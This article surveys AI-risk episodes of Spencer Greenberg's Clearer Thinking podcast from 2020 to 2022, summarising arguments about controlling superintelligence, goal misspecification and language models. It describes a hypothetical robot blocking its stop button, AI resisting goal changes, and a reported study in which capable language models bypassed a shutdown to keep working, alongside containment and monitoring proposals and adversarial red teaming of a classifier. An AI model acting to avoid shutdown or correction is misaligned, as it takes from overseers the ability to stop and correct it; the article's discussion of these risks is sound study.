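# AI risk on Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast, 2020 to 2022

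## The podcast and its AI episodes

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is a weekly podcast about ideas in general. Its host, a mathematician and entrepreneur, founded ClearerThinking.org, a website with tools for reasoning and decision-making, and released the first ten episodes together on 13 October 2020. Clearer Thinking's current description of the show lists eleven topics, including psychology, self-help and economics, with artificial intelligence sixth. AI had a similarly modest place early on, as one of eight fields in the guide *Thought-provoking episodes from 6 months of our podcast* (Muir, 2021). The show is still running, and episode 321, *The good advice you least want (with Cate Hall)* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), came out in August 2026.

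Greenberg had been recording since August 2020, mostly with people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He explained the format on the movement's forum, in *Curated conversations with brilliant effective altruists*. Each guest brings four or five "ideas that matter", and the two explore them in a discussion "rather than an interview". Guests therefore have a large say in the subject. This affects any count of AI episodes, since a researcher on AI risk may bring an idea about something else, such as group psychology.

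Greenberg described how he hosts Clearer Thinking when his colleague Uri Bram interviewed him for *Our 100th episode! (with Uri Bram and Spencer Greenberg)* (2022). He put himself at about the 78th percentile for agreeableness and said he is extremely skeptical of what people tell him. When he doubts a claim, he asks how the guest came to believe it or poses the counter-argument as a question, because he wants listeners to judge for themselves and does not want a debate. Many listeners had asked in a survey for tougher challenges, and by April 2022 he was trying to challenge guests more. Even so, if he doesn't object to something a guest says, that is poor evidence that he agrees with it.

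Greenberg also tries to keep authors from repeating the talking points of their books. When a guest gets a checkable fact wrong, he and the guest usually stop, look it up and record the passage again. The transcripts therefore contain what guests were willing to stand by, which is slightly different from what they first said.

### The period and its vocabulary

The episodes up to 30 November 2022 fall between two releases by the company OpenAI. GPT-3, a large language model, appeared in June 2020, two months before Greenberg's first recordings. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made them familiar to the public, came out on 30 November 2022.

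A few terms recur in the conversations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Timelines are estimates of when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is how fast AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

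### Which episodes, and how many

Two listings of the feed, *Explorez tous les épisodes de Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* and Play Podcasts' *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*, together cover 134 episodes from the launch to 30 November 2022. The table lists those that deal with AI or forecasting. Its dates come from the feed, and the show's website sometimes dates an episode a day later.

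| Date | Guest | Occupation at the time | Subject | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mar 2021 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist, University of Louisville | Control of superintelligence; machine consciousness | Main subject |
| 22 May 2021 | Robert Miles | Science communicator on AI safety | Why AGI could be dangerous; proposals for controlling it | Main subject |
| 15 Jul 2021 | Toby Ord | Philosopher, Oxford | Existential risks of all kinds | Touched on |
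| 15 Sep 2021 | Ben Todd | Head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours | Choosing a career for its impact | Touched on |
| 23 Sep 2021 | Daniel Kahneman | Psychologist, Princeton | Noise in human judgment | Touched on |
| 30 Sep 2021 | GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon | Language model; company founder, formerly at Google Brain | How language models work | Main subject |
| 26 Jan 2022 | Alyssa Vance | Engineer of AI systems | Economic growth; mistakes in thinking about AI | Touched on |
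| 30 Mar 2022 | Walt Hickey | Data journalist | Popular culture; how to state probabilities | Forecasting, in part |
| 18 May 2022 | Katja Grace | Researcher, AI Impacts | Social pressure in groups; decisions | Touched on |
| 8 Jun 2022 | Buck Shlegeris | Chief technology officer, Redwood Research | Being wrong; learning; alignment | Part of the episode |
| 7 Sep 2022 | William MacAskill | Philosopher, Oxford | Effects of present actions on the far future | Touched on |
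| 12 Oct 2022 | Joscha Bach | Researcher, Intel Labs | Intelligence, brains and GPT-3 | Part of the episode |
| 21 Oct 2022 | Peter Wildeford | Co-head of Rethink Priorities | Forecasting, including of AGI | Forecasting |
| 26 Oct 2022 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | What language models understand | Main subject |

Four of the 134 episodes (3%) are mainly about AI. Adding the Bach and Shlegeris episodes makes six (4.5%), and adding the six others that touch on AI makes twelve (9%). It is not always clear whether an episode should count. The description of Ada Palmer's episode on the history of censorship includes a question about censorship by AI, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours came on in January 2021 with prediction markets among his topics. Counting every such case would raise the total, but AI would still be only an occasional subject of the show.

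Three of the four main episodes came out between March and September 2021, and Sutskever's followed more than a year later. Bach, Wildeford and Sutskever all appeared within two weeks in October 2022. Episodes were not necessarily released in the order they were recorded, so this cluster may not reflect a revival of interest. Jesse Morton, a former al-Qaeda recruiter, died in December 2021, and his episode came out the following May, at least four months after the conversation. When Grace announced her own episode in *Podcast Spencer Greenberg talks to me about dealing with our*, she said only that the conversation had happened "a little while ago". Exact recording dates for the AI episodes are mostly missing, so a remark about the state of the art may be some months older than its publication date.

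Play Podcasts lists Sutskever's episode, released on 26 October 2022, as "What, if anything, do AIs understand? (with ChatGPT Co-Creator Ilya Sutskever)". ChatGPT came out five weeks later, so someone must have changed the title after the episode's release. The episode's description mentions only GPT-3.

Kahneman's episode is the only one on the list where AI appears as a rival to human judgment. He discussed the difference between bias, the average error in a set of judgments, and noise, the scatter of the errors around that average. Mean squared error equals bias² + noise². Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts give 11 and 15. Their errors are 1 and 5, so the bias is 3, the noise is 2 and the mean squared error is 9 + 4 = 13. A fixed formula that always returns the same answer for the same case has no noise of this kind, but if it learned from biased human decisions, it can keep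 their bias. Greenberg's announced questions, none of which is about misalignment, were whether machines will eventually decide better than people in every domain, how much human bias gets "baked into" them, whether anyone can compensate for that bias, and whether there are domains where human judgment will always be preferable.

### Shlegeris and Grace, spring 2022

Episodes 101 to 111, from 20 April to 29 June 2022, ranged from diet mistakes to animal welfare. Two featured researchers on the future of AI.

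Much of Clearer Thinking's *Taking pleasure in being wrong (with Buck Shlegeris)* (2022) is about how to hold accurate beliefs. Shlegeris, who worked at Redwood Research, an independent alignment research organisation, first brings up AI as an example. He recalled that around 2010, mainstream opinion seemed to be that existential risk from AI was a crazy idea. He still thinks he was right to doubt that opinion, but wrong about most of his specific beliefs about how the danger would arise, because he had mistaken refuting some weak arguments for understanding the subject. Greenberg said that the arguments of people who dismiss AI risk often "seem really weak" to him, and found it "shocking that people don't make better arguments against it". He added that a weak argument for a view does not make the view false.

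Redwood looked for present-day problems that resembled the future ones it feared, and worked on them with techniques that might still work on far more capable systems. At the time of the conversation, it was building a classifier that reads a snippet of fiction and classifies whether someone gets injured in the last sentence. Redwood wanted the classifier to miss no injuries, and would accept false alarms on 60% of harmless snippets to achieve that. Shlegeris said the task would be somewhat hard even with a 99% false-alarm rate, because neural networks learn rough shortcuts. For example, people seldom injure anyone when they act slowly and lovingly, so the classifier can miss a passage in which a parent lovingly smothers a child. Redwood had people write passages designed to fool the classifier, then trained it on them.

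Greenberg suggested generating such examples automatically. With a picture of a cat, one can add noise too slight to turn it into a duck, and keep whatever pushes the classifier towards "duck". Shlegeris replied that editing a sentence may remove the injury itself, and that anything able to check for this would already be an injury classifier. If some edits were known to leave the injury in place, he said, they would belong inside the classifier, which could rewrite each snippet until it looked as dangerous as possible and then judge the result.

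At the end of the episode, Shlegeris said that philanthropists had many tens of billions of dollars they would like to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. He proposed sorting alignment work by whether people will still want a lot of it "at the end", just before they deploy very powerful systems. He said they will want interpretability research, which tries to find out what a model is doing and why, and red teaming, the search for cases where a model behaves badly. Theoretical work on which algorithms would produce good behaviour has to come earlier. Shlegeris took this as support for Redwood's project, a "fire drill" for when a model's mistakes really matter.

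Greenberg pointed out that the same reasoning could favour the opposite choice, because if theory cannot wait, it should be done first. Shlegeris conceded much of this point. He agreed that others should be working on theory, but said that it would probably never need as many people and that he had made his own choice mostly because of personal fit. Sorting work by when people will need it gives funders a reason to support both kinds, but doesn't rank them. Shlegeris offered no timeline and no view on the speed of takeoff.

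Clearer Thinking released *Dealing with our "groupstruckness" and "boundedness" (with Katja Grace)* (2022) three weeks earlier. Grace uses "groupstruck" for the odd passivity of people in groups, even when their own safety is at stake. She started from a 1960s experiment in which researchers piped smoke into a room where people were filling out a survey. People who were alone got up fairly quickly, while people in groups of three stayed seated much longer. When Greenberg asked how this applied to AI safety, Grace said she had come to the subject through an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no signal that will ever make it socially safe to act alarmed, so people will remain passive despite the danger.

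Grace was less pessimistic. She guessed that mounting evidence does move people somewhat, especially evidence they can point to. For example, someone who merely feels strange will hesitate to say they are having a heart attack, but a reading from a monitor makes it easier. Greenberg gave his own example from late February 2020, when he published a warning about COVID and some readers angrily called him alarmist. He ended the discussion of AI with the open question of how to make it acceptable to say "we should be freaking out a little bit", and the conversation moved on to decision-making.

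### Guests from AI risk with other things to discuss

Grace's case was typical. Anna Salamon, who had left graduate school to work on existential risk from AI, appeared on launch day to discuss leaving people a line of retreat in social situations. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation, talked about postmodernism and preference falsification, the habit of hiding what one really wants. Ronny Fernandez, a philosophy student interested in alignment, discussed moral discourse. Nick Beckstead, who worked on global catastrophic risks at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained the varieties of utilitarianism. His colleague Joe Carlsmith, who researches risks to humanity's long-term future, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt (with Joe Carlsmith)* (2021).

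In 2022, guests who had worked on or written about advanced AI again came on to discuss other subjects. Tom Chivers, who had written a book about superintelligent AI and the people who worry about it, talked about misunderstandings between nerds and everyone else. Kaj Sotala, who had researched the long-term consequences of advanced AI, presented a model of the mind as many agents. Ajeya Cotra, who did research for Open Philanthropy's work on existential risks from AI, joined the scientist Michael Nielsen in August for a critique of effective altruism.

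Grace brings the count to nine guests, compared with three (Yampolskiy, Miles and Shlegeris) who worked on AI safety and came at least partly to talk about it. These counts are based on the announced subjects, and AI may have come up in any of these conversations, as it did in Grace's. Greenberg knew plenty of people who could have talked about AI risk for an hour, so the small number of AI episodes seems to result more from the format and from what he and his guests found interesting than from a lack of access.

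### The same show in 2025

By the summer of 2025, the podcast's mix of topics had changed. Podurama lists thirteen episodes of *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* from July to September, and four of them deal with AI and its dangers. Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, discussed whether AI is going to ruin everything (16 July). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, discussed autonomy and control (30 July). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed "the most important century" (27 August), his name for the idea that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn discussed climate change and the AI arms race (10 September).

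The show released four episodes about AI risk in three months in the summer of 2025, as many as it had mainly about AI in its first twenty-five months. That stretch was unusually dense, though. In the eight weeks before it, only one episode had AI in its title, and in it Greenberg faced an AI clone of himself. From May to September, four of the twenty-one episodes (19%) were about AI risk, which is still about six times the share of episodes mainly about AI before ChatGPT.

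## Roman Yampolskiy and Robert Miles on whether advanced AI can be controlled

Two episodes from spring 2021 are mainly about the danger of advanced AI. In March, Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, argued that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. In May, Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, argued that AGI will turn out badly by default but that people should be able to build a safe one. Greenberg already took the risk seriously and raised many of his objections on behalf of listeners who might not be convinced.

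### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy said in the Clearer Thinking episode *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021) that he had begun his research believing advanced AI could be controlled. He changed his mind because every component of a solution he examined seemed impossible, either provably or in practice. He explained why by going through the possible meanings of "control".

At one extreme, the system does exactly what a person orders. Yampolskiy compared this to a story in which someone wishes for a cure for cancer and the genie grants it by killing everyone. Greenberg objected that a really intelligent system would work out the intention behind an order. If he asks a friend to bring him a drink, the friend knows he doesn't mean poison. Yampolskiy replied that the friend is still guessing, and might not know whether he wants a Coke or vodka. Greenberg pointed out that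 Google guesses too, and people are happy when it guesses well, though a bad search result does little damage. He suggested that a system that only provided information might be less frightening. Yampolskiy disagreed, because people can act on information or make money from it, and they can ask about anything, including how to take over the world.

The other extreme is an ideal adviser, which knows what is good for people and acts without waiting for orders. People may like its decisions, but "you're definitely not in control by definition", and they may never get the power back. Between the extremes, the system consults the person. Yampolskiy worried about manipulation here, because a system that controls the facts can lead someone to a particular decision, much as propaganda leads voters.

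In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) illustrates four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car and its passenger. When the passenger tells the car to stop, a car under explicit control stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car does not wait for an order and stops at the gym because the passenger could use a workout.

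Yampolskiy concluded that in every such arrangement "we are either unsafe or not in control". This follows partly from his definition, under which handing over decisions is a loss of control however well they turn out. He accepts in his paper that such a loss "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". Greenberg found the adviser scarier than the system that follows orders, but did not ask whether life under a reliably benevolent adviser would be a catastrophe.

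The other half of the argument is about what the machine should aim for. Yampolskiy said that people don't know what they want and disagree with each other. Greenberg suggested that the errors might average out if many people rated many actions and the system learned from the ratings. Yampolskiy answered that the preferences would cancel out too, because for everyone who wants one thing, someone else wants the opposite. He also rejected giving people what they would want if they were wiser and better informed, saying that a wiser version of him might like wine and theatre, while he likes beer and the circus.

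Yampolskiy cited voting theory as proof that no procedure gives everyone what they want. This is true, but it doesn't follow that every compromise is unsafe, and Greenberg didn't challenge that inference. Yampolskiy suggested giving each person a virtual universe that fulfils their values completely. He admitted that this would only move the control problem, because whoever runs the hardware would control everyone's reality.

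Both guests also discussed proposals for containing an AGI, such as limiting its contact with the world or having another AI watch it, and thought none of them was sufficient. Yampolskiy compared the whole field to a fractal, because in each paper researchers solve one problem and find ten more inside the solution.

A long run of failures does not prove that control is impossible. In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone could ever think of, and that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that the control problem is unsolvable and that the best available outcome is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake.

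Two weeks before the episode, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered a similar argument from computer science, based on the theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts this theorem but points out that engineers need to understand particular programs, which they can design to be predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no method settles every mathematical statement.

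In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) go further and describe systems aligned by construction. In one design, a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the hard part in practice. So their reply weakens the claim that control is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't solve Yampolskiy's problem of saying what people want.

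*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers some evidence about the genie problem. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds. It understood the unstated limits on the order, as Greenberg had said an intelligent system should. But the question was hypothetical, and Yampolskiy was asking for a guarantee about what a far more capable system would actually do.

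Yampolskiy's publisher announced his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, under the headline "There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled". According to the announcement, he thinks nobody should develop AI without such proof.

### AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Yampolskiy used "superintelligence" in much the usual sense, but he defined AGI more broadly. People usually equate AGI with human-level AI, which he thinks understates it because humans are general only within the domain of human expertise. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If someone cut a person's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres at random, the person probably couldn't reassemble the image, whereas a neural network could learn to work with scrambled pixels. An AGI might also predict a face or a voice from DNA. AGI in Yampolskiy's sense can do more than the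 full range of human intellectual work, and he expects that even before superintelligence arrives, it will do things people cannot conceive of.

Greenberg listed four ways a machine could surpass a person: thinking faster, holding more information, running many copies in parallel, or thinking better. He said computers get the first three almost automatically, so a machine that matched human thinking would immediately be ahead overall. He also observed that in games such as chess, computers matched the best humans only briefly before overtaking them.

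Yampolskiy gave no date for AGI but said it "may be much sooner than 50 years". Greenberg cited a 2018 estimate that the computing power used for AI was doubling every 3.4 months, and asked whether more computing power would be enough. Yampolskiy said nobody knows for sure, but he saw no sign of a slowdown and thought it very plausible that neural networks would keep improving at least up to the scale of the human brain. He said a network of that size would work much faster than a brain, so "we might see super intelligent performance right away".

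This is the closest he came to a view on takeoff. He mentioned "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" without choosing between them, and he put no probability on catastrophe. The prediction of a sudden jump depends on the comparison with the brain, which Greenberg did not dispute, though he had asked whether progress might need new intellectual breakthroughs.

### Why experts worry too little

Greenberg said he was substantially more concerned about AI than most academics, and asked Yampolskiy to explain the difference. Yampolskiy was writing a paper on scepticism about AI risk and had found about 30 reasons for it. He later co-wrote a longer treatment, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). He thought much of the scepticism was motivated reasoning, since researchers whose jobs and prestige depend on AI are unlikely to accept that their work is dangerous. Some have also lived through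 "AI winters", when the field failed to keep its promises and lost its funding, and they expect another. Yampolskiy thought another winter was unlikely because so much of the money now comes from companies. He said little else about companies, although the episode's description includes the question of why they aren't more worried.

Other sceptics believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. Greenberg replied that some sociopaths are clever, and cited the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Yampolskiy agreed, though he conceded that societies have become somewhat kinder as they advanced.

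Yampolskiy's reply to people who think superintelligence is too distant to matter was that a problem a century away can still depend on design choices made now. He gave the example of early carmakers, who built electric cars, and said the world would be safer if the industry had never switched to fossil fuels. Greenberg replied that he didn't know whether superintelligence was 10 or 1,000 years away, and that this uncertainty made him more nervous because he could not justify assigning a negligible probability to its arrival in the next 25 years.

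His argument is stronger than Yampolskiy's point about motives. A researcher's stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and people who study AI risk for a living have a stake in the opposite one. Greenberg did not raise this.

### Malevolent actors and conscious machines

Yampolskiy called deliberate misuse the hardest problem because it adds a harmful purpose to all the existing risks of accident. Programmers can fix bugs, but Yampolskiy knew of no workable way to stop an insider who takes a bribe, or a terrorist who alters a well-designed system by "flipping a few bits". He answered "I don't have to pick" when Greenberg asked whether hackers or governments worried him more.

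His examples of harm became more serious as the AI became more capable. In 2021, people were already using AI to fake a chief executive's voice and request a money transfer, and he imagined a fake video of Joe Biden appearing the day before an election. With human-level AI, he said, a criminal could automate any crime and repeat it a million times with little fear of punishment.

He acknowledged that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the "bad guys" cannot either, which puts his two concerns in tension. If they somehow could, he feared torture as well as extinction. Greenberg preferred a more ordinary route to power, in which a superintelligence could earn billions by investing better than Warren Buffett, then use the money and its skills to hack companies and governments.

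Both men thought machine consciousness had little bearing on these risks. Yampolskiy joked that if a robot is chasing you to kill you, you don't care whether it feels anything. He did propose a test for consciousness, in which a system looks at new optical illusions and answers multiple-choice questions about what it perceives. If it gets 100 of them right, he would conclude that it has some kind of experience.

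Greenberg doubted that the illusion test shows that a system has experiences. Carefully chosen noise can make a network label a picture of a dog as a cat, he said, yet the network may be merely turning an input into an output. Yampolskiy accepted the comparison and said that the network does experience a cat. He believes that computation produces rudimentary consciousness as a side effect, so today's networks already have some. When Greenberg pressed him, he replied that neurons, too, only switch electricity on and off. Greenberg still thought it quite unlikely that current systems are conscious. The test shows that a system processes an illusion as people do, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about whether such processing is enough for experience.

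### Miles on goals that leave something out

Miles focused less on whether control is possible in principle than on why ordinary engineering would fail. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he imagined a robot with general intelligence whose only goal is to put a cup of tea on his desk. A vase stands in its way, and nobody has told the robot that the vase matters, so the robot will knock it over if that is the quickest route.

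Miles used a simplified model of an agent, called a utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, and the agent chooses the action that leads to the highest number. In his example, a robot scores a world with tea on the desk as 1 and any other world as 0, whether or not a vase gets broken. When Miles runs to press the stop button, letting him press it leads to 0 and blocking him leads to 1, so the robot blocks him. A smarter robot might behave well while Miles can reach the button, then break the vase once he can't.

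Miles considers generality the source of the danger. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays far better than any person, but it models only the board, so it can't plan for being switched off. A system that reasons about the world in general would plan around its own off switch as it would any other obstacle.

Miles then switched from the tea example to one he preferred, in which a company tells its AI to maximise the amount of money in a bank account. Greenberg listed strategies that would raise the balance but that the owner would hate, such as breaking the law, hacking the bank or taking out an enormous loan. A human employee would rule these out without being told. Miles said that adding prohibitions one by one doesn't solve the problem, because a system that protects the 20 things its owner values most can still sacrifice the 21st.

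Greenberg proposed an AI that wants a million dollars and no more. Miles replied that many ways of getting a million are harmful, and that uncertainty would still lead the AI to maximise. An agent that can't be sure of the outcome weighs utility by probability. If a failed plan earns nothing, a plan with a 99% chance of success is worth 990,000 (0.99 × 1,000,000), and one with a 99.9% chance is worth 999,000. The agent can always gain a little by making success more certain, so it may aim for billions to be safe or build endless machinery to recount the money.

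Programmers could instead let the AI learn what people want from examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise dogs. Miles worried that such systems are least reliable in situations unlike their training examples, and that a powerful AI would create such situations. He mentioned a classifier that labelled a picture a panda with 60% confidence and, after researchers added faint noise, a gibbon with 99% confidence.

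Toward the end, Greenberg said that many of these failures seemed to come from a lack of common sense. Miles answered that an AI's goal is code, not an English sentence that it interprets. He said "we don't really know how to" write code that tells a system to listen to people, work out what they mean and act on it.

### Instrumental convergence and existential risk

Miles explained why a machine might want to survive or gain power by distinguishing terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve something else. People who want to cure cancer, build a good stamp collection or win a marathon would all find more money useful. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for nearly any goal. For an AI, Miles expected these to include acquiring resources, staying switched on and keeping its current goals.

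He illustrated the last with a pill that would make a parent perfectly happy after killing their children. Parents would refuse it because they judge it by their current values. An AI would resist a change to its goals for the same reason, so engineers couldn't rely on their usual method of switching a system on, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this step in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, so rationality alone gives an agent no reason to keep its goals. If they are right, parents refuse the pill because they love their children, and we can infer little about agents in general from the example.

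Miles's argument for existential risk combines instrumental convergence with scarcity. Time, money, matter and energy are limited, so getting a little more of one thing usually means giving up a little of another, and a smarter agent finds more of these trades. If the agent's goal leaves out something people care about, even the continent they live on, there will probably be some way to sacrifice that thing for a slightly better result on the goal. Miles therefore thought that "a bad outcome is the default". He gave no probability for this and no view on the speed of takeoff. On timelines, he said only that AI safety has "a deadline that's plausibly in our lifetimes".

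Greenberg did more to support this case than to test it. He gave the example of a car whose poor steering hardly matters at five miles an hour but is deadly at 150. When Miles conceded that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like a utility maximiser, Greenberg replied that today's systems often do maximise an objective. Neither asked whether an AGI would pursue one fixed goal at the expense of everything else.

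Thorstad's central objection is that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an AI would seek it at any cost, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Experiments with language models offer some support to each side. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The most capable models usually bypassed the shutdown and kept working. Thorstad finds this unsurprising because the models had a task and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. But Miles's robot blocks the stop button for the same reason, so the result fits his argument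 well.

A plain instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated resistance in some models, but not all. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated it in all three models tested. These results count against Miles, who had not expected ordinary language to affect a system's goals so easily. However, none of these models could have done serious harm, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) supports his view that a superintelligence would foresee a shutdown and prepare for it.

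### The unilateralist's curse, and a safe design

Greenberg raised the idea of building only narrow systems if general ones are dangerous, but he noted that general systems are more useful and that many well-funded people are trying to build them. Miles added that if everyone who cared about safety stayed away, only people who didn't care would be left to build them. Greenberg thought this reasoning could lead to an arms race if several groups each decided that they couldn't trust the others.

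Miles connected this to the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has misjudged it most. Greenberg's example was 20 governments considering whether to alter the atmosphere to stop global warming. If it is a bad idea and each government independently has a 5% chance of thinking it is a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 governments, it is over 99%.

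Miles thought it was plausibly best to leave AGI alone or pursue it very slowly, but that humanity is too poorly coordinated to do either. He therefore favoured safety methods that also make a system more capable, because a safe system protects nobody if another AGI is built first. He also wanted developers to understand that winning the race with an unsafe AGI is worthless: "You get to be the king of the world, but the world is destroyed".

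Greenberg ended with the doubt that every safety proposal seemed to fail at the last step, like a design for a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy later made the same comparison on Lex Fridman's podcast, likening permanent control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine". *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares his reasoning there with that of LeCun, who thinks such fears are overstated. It finds that the two agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

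Miles responded differently to Greenberg's comparison, saying that containing an unsafe superintelligence might well be hopeless, but that people should be able to build one that doesn't need to be contained because it is trying to do what they want. Greenberg pointed to altruistic humans as evidence that a general intelligence can be safe to have around. Miles replied that building a safe one might take "a fairly fundamental change in approach".

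## Four conversations on what language models can do and where they lead

In four other episodes, Greenberg and his guests started from systems that people could already use, above all GPT-3, rather than the machines that nobody had built, which Yampolskiy and Miles discussed. They talked about what such systems understand and how far the same methods could go. The episodes with Jeremy Nixon in 2021 and Ilya Sutskever in 2022 focus almost entirely on these questions. The episodes with Alyssa Vance and Joscha Bach, both released in 2022, cover AI as one of several subjects. Vance's was probably recorded in 2021, since Greenberg wonders in it how "2021 propaganda" will look in 50 years.

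### GPT-3 as a guest

GPT-3 continues a piece of text with words that are likely to come next. For Clearer Thinking's *An interview with an A.I* (2021), Greenberg turned this into an interview by giving the model the beginning of a transcript to continue. This prompt introduced a podcast host and an AI with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. It described the AI as "amazingly intelligent" and ended with Greenberg's welcome and a label for the AI's reply. The model filled in the reply, Greenberg wrote his next line, and they continued taking turns. The show's producer, Josh Castle, read GPT-3's lines aloud.

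Greenberg knew that people who show off GPT-3's writing may have picked the best of 50 attempts, so he allowed himself two attempts per line and used the better one. He admitted that he had broken this rule once or twice, redone one part with a different prompt, and assembled the interview from several long pieces. Listeners still got a much fairer sample than the best of 50 attempts, though the flattering prompt pushed the model towards boasting.

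When Greenberg said that GPT-3 could produce intelligent-sounding things, it generated the reply "I'm not just saying intelligent things. I am intelligent." He objected that those words might simply be likely to follow his own. He then asked for a definition of intelligence and got one he couldn't find on Google, about learning from experience and choosing behaviour that serves one's goals. GPT-3 also produced a step-by-step account of how it had arrived at the definition, which Greenberg didn't believe because the model only generates likely text.

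Other answers were less impressive. When asked whether humans should fear AI, GPT-3 first gave no opinion, then answered no, and kept repeating that answer until Greenberg changed a setting that discourages repetition. In the last part of the interview, GPT-3 wrote Greenberg's lines as well as its own, which Castle revealed only afterwards.

### Next-word prediction and few-shot learning

Nixon, who had worked at Google Brain, explained to Greenberg why a model learns so much from such a narrow task. Image classifiers have traditionally needed people to label thousands of pictures as "dog" or "cat", but text already contains the next word a language model has to predict, so developers can train the model on a large part of the web without labellers. To predict that text well, the model has to learn how people write about all kinds of subjects. Greenberg added that the text includes poems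 and translations, so a good predictor must also learn something about writing and translating.

This also changes how people get a model to do a new task. In few-shot learning, the user puts between one and about five worked examples in the prompt. For instance, someone who wants translations can write a few English sentences, each followed by its French version, then add a new English sentence and let GPT-3 continue. The model's parameters don't change. Greenberg suggested that the examples merely activate a part of the network that has already learned the task, and Nixon agreed. This would explain why few-shot learning is quick.

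A likely continuation can be false, and Greenberg pointed out that GPT-3 can't tell which of its sources are reliable. For example, in his own interview he asked GPT-3 to impersonate the philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and it gave a reason for helping distant strangers that had nothing to do with consequences. Utilitarians hold that only consequences matter, and Greenberg noticed the error. But he didn't correct GPT-3's description of the "repugnant conclusion" as a world with more people and the same average happiness. The actual puzzle is whether an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

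Nixon said Google preferred to answer questions by quoting a web page, whose reputation the reader can check. For generated text, he suggested training models to distinguish reliable sources, such as scientific papers, from doubtful ones, and warning users when a model's confidence is low. He expected truthfulness to be a major research problem for the next five years or so.

Nixon didn't think copywriters and other professional writers needed to worry much yet. GPT-3 got too many details wrong, so he expected their work to shift towards checking and editing, with humans involved for at least another five years and perhaps ten. Greenberg replied that ten years isn't very long for a young person choosing a career. Nixon advised avoiding repetitive work that takes little creativity.

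### From prediction to understanding

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a stronger claim in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He imagined a system that has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the name. An attentive reader may be able to narrow it down to two or three suspects, and Sutskever argued that a system that can do the same must have understood something significant about the book.

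He added that "understanding" is a vague concept, but anyone can measure how well a network predicts text. Researchers can therefore improve prediction and expect understanding to come with it.

The argument is convincing for a system that predicts extremely well, which is the case Sutskever described. It applies less to a mediocre predictor, which might guess the culprit from genre conventions, such as the least suspicious character being guilty. How much GPT-3 understood is therefore a separate question, which Bach had discussed two weeks earlier.

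In Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), Bach defined intelligence as the ability to make models, usually to control something. He said GPT-3 learns which words go together but has much more difficulty discovering the causal structure behind them. People learn patterns in infancy and later look mostly for the systems that produce them. Greenberg drew out two more differences. GPT-3 passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can approximate an algorithm but can't keep running one until it finishes, and it has no body to try things out with.

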